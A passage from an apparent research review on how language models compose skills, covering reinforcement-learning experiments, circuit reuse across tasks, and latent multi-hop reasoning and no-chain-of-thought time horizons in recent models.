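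The same thing happened when they removed a routing mechanism. Training on compositions that used it largely restored performance, and shorter compositions worked better than longer ones, perhaps because they made the route easier to learn. A model thus seems to need practice connecting a skill or route to others, even after learning it.

Generalisation was strongest when supervised training and reinforcement learning used entirely different compositions, and weakest when the supervised data already contained every composition used in reinforcement learning. It was also better when the supervised data covered all the functions. With full coverage, accuracy on new three-step compositions rose from 22% to 55% during reinforcement learning. When four functions were missing, accuracy rose only from 15% to 36%.

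### Creating composition or strengthening it

Kong and colleagues' models had seen three-step solutions before reinforcement learning began, while Yuan and colleagues' models had seen only single functions. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested whether such exposure matters. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers. In a composed problem, the answer to one part becomes a number in the next.

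One version of the model saw two-part problems in supervised training, and another saw only separate problems. Both then practised problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning. The first improved substantially, but the second did not improve, even though it had learned the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning strengthens composition but does not create it, and they acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

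| Study | Compositions in supervised training | Practice in reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none | single functions | almost no success on chains of three |
| Yuan and colleagues | none | pairs | 5% to about 30% on chains of three |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | three steps | single skills and routes | 4.8% to 14.8% on four steps |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | three steps | three steps | 4.8% to 42.6% on four steps |
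| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none | three to five parts | no improvement on three to five parts |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | two parts | three to five parts | substantial improvement on three to five parts |

In *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark by Sun, Hu and colleagues, models practised pairs of skills separately. They often scored more than 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that required both, except when the skills were conceptually similar. The training deliberately excluded problems that combined the skills, so the result matches the first row of the table, as Yuan and colleagues point out. It does not show what practice on combined problems would have achieved, and therefore is not further evidence against creation.

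The conflict with *Select and Improve* is more serious, but the two experiments probably differ in how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues used pairs, the shortest possible compositions. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training skipped the problem if all of them failed, because equal rewards don't show which attempt was better. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the 16 will succeed about 81% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a smaller model, eight attempts and at least three parts per problem. If each attempt had a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one of the eight would succeed less than 1% of the time, which is close to the case in which $p$ is zero.

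That explanation is plausible but untested, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on two-part problems with the model that had never seen any. They also penalised the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, whereas Yuan and colleagues set that penalty to zero. Using reinforcement learning to train the smaller model on two-part problems, with and without the penalty, would show much more about the disagreement than comparing final scores again.

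It is hard to say that reinforcement learning created the ability to compose functions, because Llama was presumably trained on a great deal of code with nested calls such as f(g(x)) and may already have been able to work through them. The new function names rule out memorised answers, but not this general ability. The first stage of fine-tuning rewarded Llama for explaining one function at a time, which might be why more than half its later responses ignored the second function. If so, reinforcement learning partly removed a habit that the experiment had produced.

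*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a transformer whose pretraining data is fully known. The model first learned chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then underwent reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Afterwards, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning, by contrast, improved performance early and then levelled off. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning can build new strategies. But the pretraining data already contained chains of rewrites, so the model did not have to discover chaining.

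In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested a harder setting. They showed models grids of numbers before and after a change and asked for a program that would make the same change, using 119 basic operations. After supervised training on programs with one operation, reinforcement learning produced no successful compositions. The prompts in the string experiments state which functions to apply, but here the model has to discover them. Even ignoring the operations' arguments, there are 14,161 ordered pairs of operations, so a model is unlikely to find the right one by chance.

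Supervised examples with two operations helped only when no single operation could produce the same result. For example, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so a model can learn that example without combining operations. With 250 suitable examples, the share of two-operation tasks that a model solved within 64 attempts rose from 0% to 33.6%. Reinforcement learning then added only 2.1 percentage points and did not improve performance on programs with three or four operations. These results come from a workshop poster, which gives few details of the training. They support Pruthi and colleagues' earlier finding that many supposed tests of composition have shortcuts, and show that training examples can have them too.

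Together, the studies indicate that reinforcement learning can make occasional composition fairly reliable and extend it to longer chains, if the model practises composed problems and sometimes solves them. None clearly shows that reinforcement learning can produce composition in a model with no earlier experience of anything similar.

### Practising parts or whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of models trained on tasks involving data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer program. One set trained only on atomic tasks and the other only on compound tasks, for the same number of steps. In an atomic task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a compound task, it has to perform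 several such operations in a row, each on the result of the one before. The problems had lengths of 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the test.

Practice on atomic tasks often improved them but did little for compound tasks. Practice on compound tasks substantially improved compound tasks and usually helped with atomic ones as well. He and colleagues found this asymmetry with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of composition:

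- **One repeated operation**, such as a series of insertions. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets each operation right 98% of the time would complete 30 without a mistake only about 55% of the time.
- **Different operations in sequence**, such as insertions mixed with deletions. The model trained on atomic tasks stayed close to the original model as the number of switches between operations grew. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also showed the asymmetry here.
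- **Branches that later merge**, as when a program builds a tree by summarising parts of a list and then combining the summaries. The model has to find results from much earlier in its reasoning, not just the latest one.

Part of the advantage could come from extra practice, because each compound problem contains many operations. But extra practice cannot explain the results on branching tasks, where all the models were nearly perfect on the atomic steps. As the problems grew, the model trained on atomic tasks soon fell almost to zero on the whole task. The model trained on compound tasks also deteriorated quickly but did much better, so it must have learned something about how to coordinate the steps. He and colleagues also report preliminary evidence of the asymmetry in tasks where models use software tools.

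They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions generated by a program. The supervised model did well on problems of the lengths it was trained on but much worse on longer ones, even though every solution followed a regular template. This comparison is fairer to supervised training than the one with rejection fine-tuning, because the model did not have to find correct training solutions itself.

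Ma and Anand found that composed examples helped with shorter problems more than longer ones. Adding 500 three-operation programs to the supervised data raised success on two-operation tasks from 20.4% to 28.2% and on three-operation tasks from 1.0% to 10.6%, but on four-operation tasks only from 1.4% to 2.4%. Training on a chain of operations also gives a model practice on the shorter chains within it, but doesn't show the model how to keep track of a longer one.

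*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary mathematics problems. It joins two existing problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. The researchers then test models on chains of three problems, longer than any in training. The table gives the average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Training on separate problems | Training that includes chains of two | Difference |
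|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% | 29.12 points |
| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% | 27.31 points |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% | 10.26 points |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% | 19.89 points |

Every model improved, and the gains were largest where the starting score was lowest. The gains did not depend simply on size, since the 30-billion-parameter model gained more than the 14-billion one. Models trained on separate problems could already solve many chains, so training on joined problems improved an existing ability. *Composition-RL* also offers an explanation that doesn't involve new composition skills. Getting the final answer to a joined problem right usually requires solving the first part correctly, so rewarding the final answer indirectly checks an intermediate step.

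### New structure and more steps

A model that goes from solving two-step problems to solving four-step ones may have learned to combine parts in new ways, or only to continue a familiar process for longer. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) use the arithmetic task Countdown to separate these possibilities. They represent each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. The expressions $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ and $a-(b\times(c+d))$ both use four numbers and three operations, but their trees have different shapes. The first is balanced because it combines two small calculations. The second is right-heavy because two of its three operations are on the right side.

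After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and use new tree shapes. Their success with new shapes is evidence that they reused smaller calculations in new arrangements, which success on longer puzzles alone would not show. Models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones, and right-heavy trees remained unreliable even when the depth was the same. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a composition is. Right-heavy trees may be harder because a model writing the expression from left to right has to choose the first number before working out the rest.

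Countdown also requires the model to choose the operations, because the prompt gives only the numbers and the target. Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied a simpler choice, whether to work forwards or backwards. Some of their problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The first kind is easier to solve forwards and the second is easier to solve backwards. They fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mixture of both for each kind of problem.

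On problems with six to nine operations, reinforcement learning brought the forward model to 58.3% and the backward model to 50.8%, while the mixed model rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The mixed model learned to use the right method for each kind of problem within about 40 training steps, then kept improving at carrying the methods out. This fits the wider claim that post-training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. It is also behavioural evidence that the model selects between methods, though the choice was simple because there were only two and the wording of the problem made the suitable one obvious.

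### From written reasoning to internal modules

Nearly all this evidence concerns answers and written steps. Reinforcement learning may have only taught the model to write down the output of func_16 and then apply func_2 to that text, with little change to the weights that compute each function. This is plausible because the model succeeded on functions it had never practised combining, which suggests that it learned a general way of handling nested calls. That success does not show whether the network uses the same module for func_16 alone and inside a chain.

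Kong and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence from models outside their string experiments. They compared solutions to 643 mathematics problems from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version trained to reason at length. They used a language model to help divide each solution into skills, and found that the second model used more varied sequences of two or three skills. Length could explain some of this difference, since longer solutions tend to contain more varied sequences. The comparison also examines only the text of the solutions, not the models' internal computation.

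The other evidence comes from inside a model, Gemma-2-2b-it. Kong and colleagues analyzed it with sparse autoencoders and used a statistical method to estimate which features influence which others. Some features seemed to correspond to mathematical operations, and others to choices about which operation to apply. They see this as confirmation that skills and routes exist inside real models. But they did not test the features by changing them, and an analysis of one model cannot show what reinforcement learning added.

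A direct test would be to find the weights for func_16 before reinforcement learning, disable them afterwards, and check whether only the chains containing func_16 fail. A second test would be to replace the written result of func_16 halfway through a solution. If the model still gave the original answer, it was not relying on the written step.

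## Whether different tasks use the same components

Researchers have disabled the weights for single operations in other trained networks to see which abilities the networks lose. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) did this with networks that had learned a two-part rule. In one version, the network had to pick the odd one out of four images, each showing two shapes. Three images followed the rule, with one shape inside the other and touching it. The fourth broke at least one part of the rule.

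A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results. It could also compare each image with a stored template of the whole rule, in which case it would have no separate part for "inside". To look for such a part, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask over the network's weights, much as Csordás and colleagues had done, on problems in which only "inside" mattered. They then tested the weights in the mask, and the rest of the network without them, on problems in which the odd image broke just one part of the rule. If the network checks the two parts separately, the results should look like this:

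| Weights left in the network | Odd image breaks "inside" | Odd image breaks "touching" |
|---|---|---|
| only the mask for "inside" | succeeds | fails |
| everything except the mask for "inside" | fails | succeeds |

With a single template, the two columns would be the same.

Lepori and colleagues ran the test on image networks, with rules that each paired two of the concepts "inside", "touching" and "number". They also ran it on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, with rules about grammatical agreement. For example, three sentences had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the odd one out had either a plural subject or a plural verb. The results were generally in the expected direction, although most networks did not separate the parts perfectly. When image networks learned a rule about number and touching, a small module handled touching, but the check for number seemed to involve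 weights throughout the network.

A trained mask can be misleading, because choosing weights from a large random network sometimes produces a function that the network never learned. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the test on untrained networks. Three of the results, including the weak one for number, did not differ significantly from the untrained networks' results, but the others did.

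Removing a module from BERT-Small separated the two parts of a rule more reliably when the model started from pretrained weights than when it started from random weights, and the results varied less between training runs. Pretraining did not have these benefits in the image networks.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can produce separate parts within one task. They provide less evidence about reuse, because each network learned a single rule and its module for "inside" was never needed for another rule. They also don't test chaining, because although the network needs both checks to succeed, neither check takes the other's result as its input.

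### Names and colours in GPT-2

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines whether a pretrained model, GPT-2 Medium, uses the same components for two tasks. The first is the task with Juana and Kristi, in which the model should continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Kevin Wang and others had already traced how a smaller version of GPT-2 does this. In the second task, the prompt might mention a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

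The model handles the names in three steps. Some attention heads detect that "Kristi" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to mark "Kristi" as the name to avoid. Mover heads, which copy whatever they attend to into the prediction, then attend to "Juana". With the colours, heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and mover heads copy a colour at the end. The middle step is different, because content gatherer heads direct the mover heads towards the right answer instead of away from a wrong one. When Merullo and colleagues blocked the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as picking one of the three colours at random.

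The two circuits together contain 32 heads and share 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads, for an index of about 0.04. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap, though. Merullo and colleagues point out that in the smaller GPT-2, a known circuit for comparing numbers shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names.

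GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour task right, though it always chose one of the three colours in the question. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colours, along with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. This raised accuracy to 93.7% without causing any new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

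The higher accuracy is weaker evidence than the inhibition heads' effect on the mover heads, because the experimenters supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Pointing a head that suppresses words at the wrong answers would help on almost any task. After the edit, the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours and at least as much to the right one, and their contribution to the correct prediction roughly tripled. They therefore responded to the inhibition signal as they do with names, even though the model does not normally make good use of that connection for colours. This is evidence of a shared function, because Merullo and colleagues could predict the effect of an edit in one task from what they knew about another.

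Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 does not use the connection on its own because the information about the pencil arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13, and the three inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Within one forward pass, a head cannot use a result from a later layer. A network can therefore have a useful module but be unable to use it for a particular task.

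### Ten string operations

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, compared circuits for ten tasks, but in a much more specialised model. Although they call it a language model, it is an encoder-decoder transformer with about 58 million parameters that they trained from scratch on a single artificial dataset. It had never seen ordinary text. Six of its operations edit one string of symbols:

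| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| copy | A B C D |
| echo | A B C D D |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| reverse | D C B A |
| swap | D B C A |
| shift | B C D A |

The other four operations join two strings or remove one of them.

To find each circuit, Mondorf and colleagues trained a mask over the activations of individual neurons. They held activations outside the circuit at their average over examples of the operation. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could all copy a string, but the copy circuit could not perform echo, repeat or swap. It was the smallest of the ten circuits and was largely contained in the others. One would expect this if the model has a copying procedure that several operations use.

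Overlap poorly predicted which circuits could replace one another. Most pairs had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, while reverse, swap and shift scored between 0.36 and 0.42 with each other. Yet these three circuits did worse on other tasks than circuits with less overlap. The lower range is also close to what chance would give for large circuits. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random circuits of that size would score about 0.24.

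Cross-task tests can overstate how well a circuit for one task performs another. On the swap task, the copy circuit matched the full model's predictions with a score of 0.64 out of 1, but the score fell to 0.01 when Mondorf and colleagues counted only the symbols on which copying and swapping disagree. Swapping changes only the two ends of a string, so a circuit that ignores the instruction and copies everything will still get the middle right. The fixed activations may also have biased the circuit toward copying, since their values came from copying examples. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit's behaviour depends partly on what they exclude from it.

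### Adding circuits together

If circuits are reusable parts, combining them might produce new abilities. Mondorf and colleagues combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either one. The union of the repeat and reverse circuits echoed a string correctly 78% of the time, although neither circuit could do so alone. The union of swap and reverse shifted a string correctly 33% of the time. However, adding the swap circuit to the reverse circuit reduced accuracy at reversing strings from 96% to 45%.

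Producing an echo with the union of the repeat and reverse circuits is not chaining, because running the two operations in sequence, in either order, turns A B C into C B A C B A, whereas the echo is A B C C. The full model had learned to echo during training, so the union may recover that ability by restoring more of the network. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that adding the second circuit moves the activations towards a state in which the model can perform one of its trained tasks. Comparing this with adding equally large random sets of activations would show how much the result depends on the particular circuit.

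Two-step arithmetic is a better case for a union of circuits, because the whole task consists of two smaller ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, used problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. They found one circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division. They report that the union of these circuits approximates the circuit for the two-step problems, and that using the union improved fine-tuning on those problems.

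This supports reuse, but the union is only a list of components. It does not show that the model computes 16 and passes it to the multiplication circuit. An experimenter could test that by replacing the model's representation of 16 with its representation of 12 and checking whether the answer changes from 720 to 540.

Wang and colleagues also found that a list of components can leave out much of what a model learns. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models were initially bad at, and compared the circuits at successive stages. In three tasks, the connections in the circuits changed at two to three times the rate of the components. The same components can therefore be part of both a poor solution and a good one, with different connections between them. Giving more trainable weights to the layers whose connections changed most improved performance by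 2.46% on average over a standard fine-tuning method.

### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani object that the studies of GPT-2 and the string operations do not rule out components that every task needs. They tested for such components on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the task with two names, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. Their main comparison covered five models with up to 4 billion parameters.

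The paper defines "reuse" as the share of one example's circuit (the top 10% of components) that recurs in at least half of the task's examples, which is narrower than reuse across tasks. It measures this share, and how specific the circuits are to a task, using two methods for scoring components, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse across examples | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
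|---|---|---|---|
| attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| individual neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| individual neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The contrast between large components and neurons thus holds with either method. The neuron circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except those for the two sets of science questions. Tasks could still share functions at a finer level. For example, a general function for capitalising words might use different neurons for different words, and counting shared neurons would not reveal it.

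Components that appeared in many examples were not always necessary either. Removing the circuits of heads and MLP blocks usually harmed a task more than removing random components of the same types, but how much more depended on the scoring method. On the necessity scale described earlier, the average was 0.56 for EAP-IG and 0.11 for RelP. Circuits for Boolean logic were consistent across examples, yet removing them did little more harm than removing a random set of components.

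Li and Subramani then split each pair of circuits into components used by both tasks and components used by only one, keeping only those that appeared in every example of a task. For five of the six tasks, the shared components mattered most. Removing a task's exclusive components generally harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. The exception was addition, where removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This was the closest the experiment came to finding a module that serves a single task.

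In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is common in heads that contribute nothing. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. These two might be general-purpose modules, but Li and Subramani regard this evidence as preliminary.

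The objection weakens any argument that relies on overlap alone. It weakens the findings about GPT-2 less, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so the overlap cannot come from MLP blocks that appear in every circuit. They also worked out what the shared heads did and tested a connection between them. The objection is more serious for the union test on arithmetic, because Wang and colleagues used EAP-IG too. If that method finds much the same components for most tasks, the union of two unrelated circuits might also resemble the circuit for two-step arithmetic.

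Li and Subramani also followed one model, OLMo-2-1B, through pretraining. Reuse across examples was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined after that. The model may have begun with general processing and gradually developed more specialised routes for particular inputs. But its accuracy on the tasks stayed near chance for most of training, so it is hard to tell whether the circuits were doing anything useful. The decline is also not direct evidence about sharing between tasks.

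### The same heads with a different question

A shared component might still behave differently across tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, tested this by changing the question in a prompt while keeping the facts the same. Each prompt specifies whether there is an arrow from A to B, from B to C and from A to C. One question is whether A leads to C through B, and another is whether there is a direct arrow from A to C. If only the direct arrow is missing, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

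Mohapatra and Bassett selected three attention heads at increasing depths, H1, H2 and H3, in each of five models. They shifted one head's output slightly in a fixed direction and measured the effect on later parts of the model. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, changing the question from the path to the direct arrow changed how the same three heads affected one another. H1's effect on H3 rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238, in standardised units, and its effect on H2 went from −0.0145 to almost zero.

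In another experiment, each prompt asked either whether fact 1 was true or whether fact 2 was true. Mohapatra and Bassett calculated the average difference between a model's activations for the two questions, then added it to the residual stream at an early layer while the prompt still asked about fact 1. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B answered as if the prompt had asked about fact 2. With edits in both directions, the models switched their answers on all 512 prompts for which the two answers differed. Random edits left the answers unchanged.

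Later heads also switched from fact 1 to fact 2. H3 responded mainly to changes in fact 1 before the edit, which raised the share of its response that came from fact 2 by 97 percentage points in Gemma and 92 in Qwen. Many other heads shifted similarly, especially in deeper layers. Restoring either H2 or H3 to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer, so neither head alone was responsible for the switch.

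This is causal evidence that a signal inside the network selects which fact the later heads use, even when that signal contradicts the written question. However, the model performs the same operation on either fact, so the signal selects only the input to that operation.

The result is also consistent with H3 having a single function. If that function is to pass on whichever fact the model is searching for, the edit changed only its target, whereas if it is to output fact 1, the edit changed the function itself. Similarly, a mover head in GPT-2 copies a name in one task and a colour in the other.

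The connections between heads are harder to explain in this way. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett estimated how a change in H2's output would affect H3, once with the early edit and once without it. They then used these estimates to predict the effect of a new change in H2. The estimate from the matching condition had 53.6% less squared error than the average of the two estimates in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. The effect of H2 on H3 therefore depended strongly on the task in Gemma, while in Qwen the average predicted it almost as well.

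Mohapatra and Bassett also tested versions of Gemma and Qwen that they had fine-tuned on questions about whether two arrows were both present. If one arrow is missing, adding the other cannot change the answer. They pushed H2 in the same way whether or not the other arrow was present. When it was present, so that the pushed fact could affect the answer, H3's squared response was 1.4 times as strong in Gemma and 1.5 times as strong in Qwen as when it was missing. Since the push was identical, the difference must have come from the surrounding computation.

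### From shared components to shared functions

Whether two tasks share a function depends partly on how broadly a researcher defines it. "Copies the word that earlier heads point to" fits both GPT-2 tasks, whereas "finds who received the gift" fits only one. Almost any two uses of a component could count as the same function if the description is vague enough. A good safeguard is to settle on a description in one task and use it to predict what an edit will do in another. High overlap in components is not enough to pass this test. The GPT-2 experiment passes it for the link between inhibition and mover heads, but only for one pair of tasks and with help from the experimenters.

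By this standard, there is good evidence that language models reuse small, general operations across tasks, such as spotting a repeated word, suppressing an option or copying a word into the answer, but much less evidence that they reuse larger procedures. The closest case is the model trained on string operations, in which several circuits seem to contain a copying procedure, but that model learned only string operations. Judging by the results on task context, even a small shared operation may affect the answer differently depending on the task that the rest of the network is performing.

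Small operations of this kind are too limited to be sub-policies by themselves. A copying head operates within one forward pass and has no goal or stopping point of its own. A network could build longer procedures from heads like these, but only if the result of one operation reliably becomes the input of the next. In the GPT-2 experiment, this connection worked for colours only after the experimenters intervened.

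## Two-step problems solved without writing out the steps

Models larger than GPT-2 can sometimes pass a result from one step to the next within a single forward pass. For example, a model may have to give the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* without writing anything first. It could identify the author as John Boyne and then retrieve his birth year, 1971, or it could retrieve the year directly from the book without identifying him.

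### The compositionality gap

Models often fail such questions even when they can name the author and give that author's birth year. Press and colleagues (2022) called this the compositionality gap, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. The gap is the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both steps correctly when asked separately. For example, if a model knows the author and the author's birth year for 60 books out of 100, but goes from title to year correctly for only 36 of those 60, the gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 books don't count because the model lacks at least one of the facts it needs.

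*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on 18 tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. Each prompt contained ten example inputs with their final answers, then a new input. For Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. The paper also compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
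|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink between the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The two reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their scores do not measure what one forward pass can do.

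Part of the gap may come from difficulty recognising the task. The prompts didn't name the operations, so a model had to infer from the examples that it should, for example, add 100 and then double the result. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. But the gap also appears on ordinary questions. *Omanic* (2026) tested several models on multi-step questions and found that, even when they got every step right separately, they answered only about 60% of the full questions directly.

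A correct answer may also come from a shortcut, such as a sentence in the training data that mentions both the book and the year. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate result was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. A general mechanism for chaining facts should not depend so heavily on the type of intermediate result.

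*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided shortcuts by using invented facts. After fine-tuning, models could recall each fact perfectly, but without written reasoning they combined two of them no better than chance. They could combine an invented fact with one already familiar from pretraining.

### Longer chains in frontier models

Newer models can do much more without visible reasoning. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems, meaning that it solves half of the problems that take a person that long. He also found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. However, Opus 4.5 estimated the human times.

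*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes without chain of thought on a broader set of tasks. This estimate is very uncertain because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra. The fitted horizon was 2.5 hours on the real tasks, but fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary sets of harder problems and assumed Astra would fail them all. Astra also correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a test of chained lookups, with chains of up to ten steps. This result is the most relevant to chaining and doesn't depend on the assumption about harder problems.

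Chaining facts from memory is harder. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 puzzles and checked that neither model used any reasoning tokens. In one puzzle, the model is given a city and must identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Each row of the table adds one step to the row above.

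| How the puzzle identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact, so Astra's fall from 62% to 20% is probably due to the length of the chain rather than missing knowledge. The percentages are rough, since each comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. Subramani also did not test every fact separately, so the results can't be used to calculate a compositionality gap. Subramani estimates that when some of the facts are fairly rare, Astra can manage four or five steps and Sol two or three.

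A model that answers without written reasoning can still compute at many token positions. In the study that estimated Astra's horizon, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. The numbers contain no intermediate results, but they give the network extra positions at which to compute.

### Two routes to the same answer

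To find out how models reach their correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the conversion that normally follows the last layer, producing a ranking of possible next tokens. They tracked the input $x$, the intermediate result $f(x)$ and the answer $g(f(x))$ through the layers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, scoring each by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

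When the task was to give a word's antonym in Spanish, the English antonym usually became prominent before the Spanish answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this route compositional. They call the route direct when the intermediate result left no detectable trace, as happened with the director's name when the task was to give the birth year of a film's director. The split was fairly sharp, with 82% of examples scoring either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 for the intermediate result.

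The route a model used was a poor predictor of whether it would succeed. Accuracy on a task correlated only weakly with the strength of the intermediate result ($r^2 = 0.22$). The intermediate result was often present even when the model answered incorrectly, so a model can compute the first step and still fail to use its result.

The geometry of the model's vocabulary was a better predictor of the route. Each token has an input vector, or embedding, and an output vector, which the model uses to score the token as a possible prediction. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector $t$ to the input takes the model close to the answer:

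$$e_x + t \approx u_{g(f(x))},$$

where $e_x$ is the input's embedding and $u_{g(f(x))}$ is the answer's output vector. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated $t$ for each task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the fixed shift worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result tended to be ($r^2 = 0.65$). The average across four other models was 0.66.

One proposed explanation is that a model treats a relation as a single unit if pretraining has given it a good representation of that relation, and otherwise breaks it into steps. "Film to director's birth year" could then be one operation for the network, even though people would describe it as two. However, the correlation supporting this covers only about a dozen tasks, and it fell to 0.30 with another method of reading the activations. Years may also have similar output vectors, in which case a single shift would fit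 any task with years as answers fairly well.

The logit lens detects only information in roughly the format of the output, so a model may have computed an intermediate step even when the lens shows no trace of it. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore also swapped intermediate results between runs. They took a vector from a run that translated one word's antonym into German and inserted it into a run that translated a second word's antonym into Spanish. If the vector held only the first word's antonym, the model should give that antonym in Spanish. The score for the original answer fell by 0.95, but the score for the predicted Spanish answer rose by only 0.20. The score for the first word's antonym in German rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried part of the German task or its answer. This is partial evidence of chaining, and the effects were smaller in tasks about companies.

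### The order of steps across layers

Yang and colleagues looked for a consistent order in 15 two-step tasks, using four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts gave five examples, such as "fast" paired with "Slow", without stating the rule. The researchers blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. The model couldn't work out the task when the block started very early, but a late enough block made no difference.

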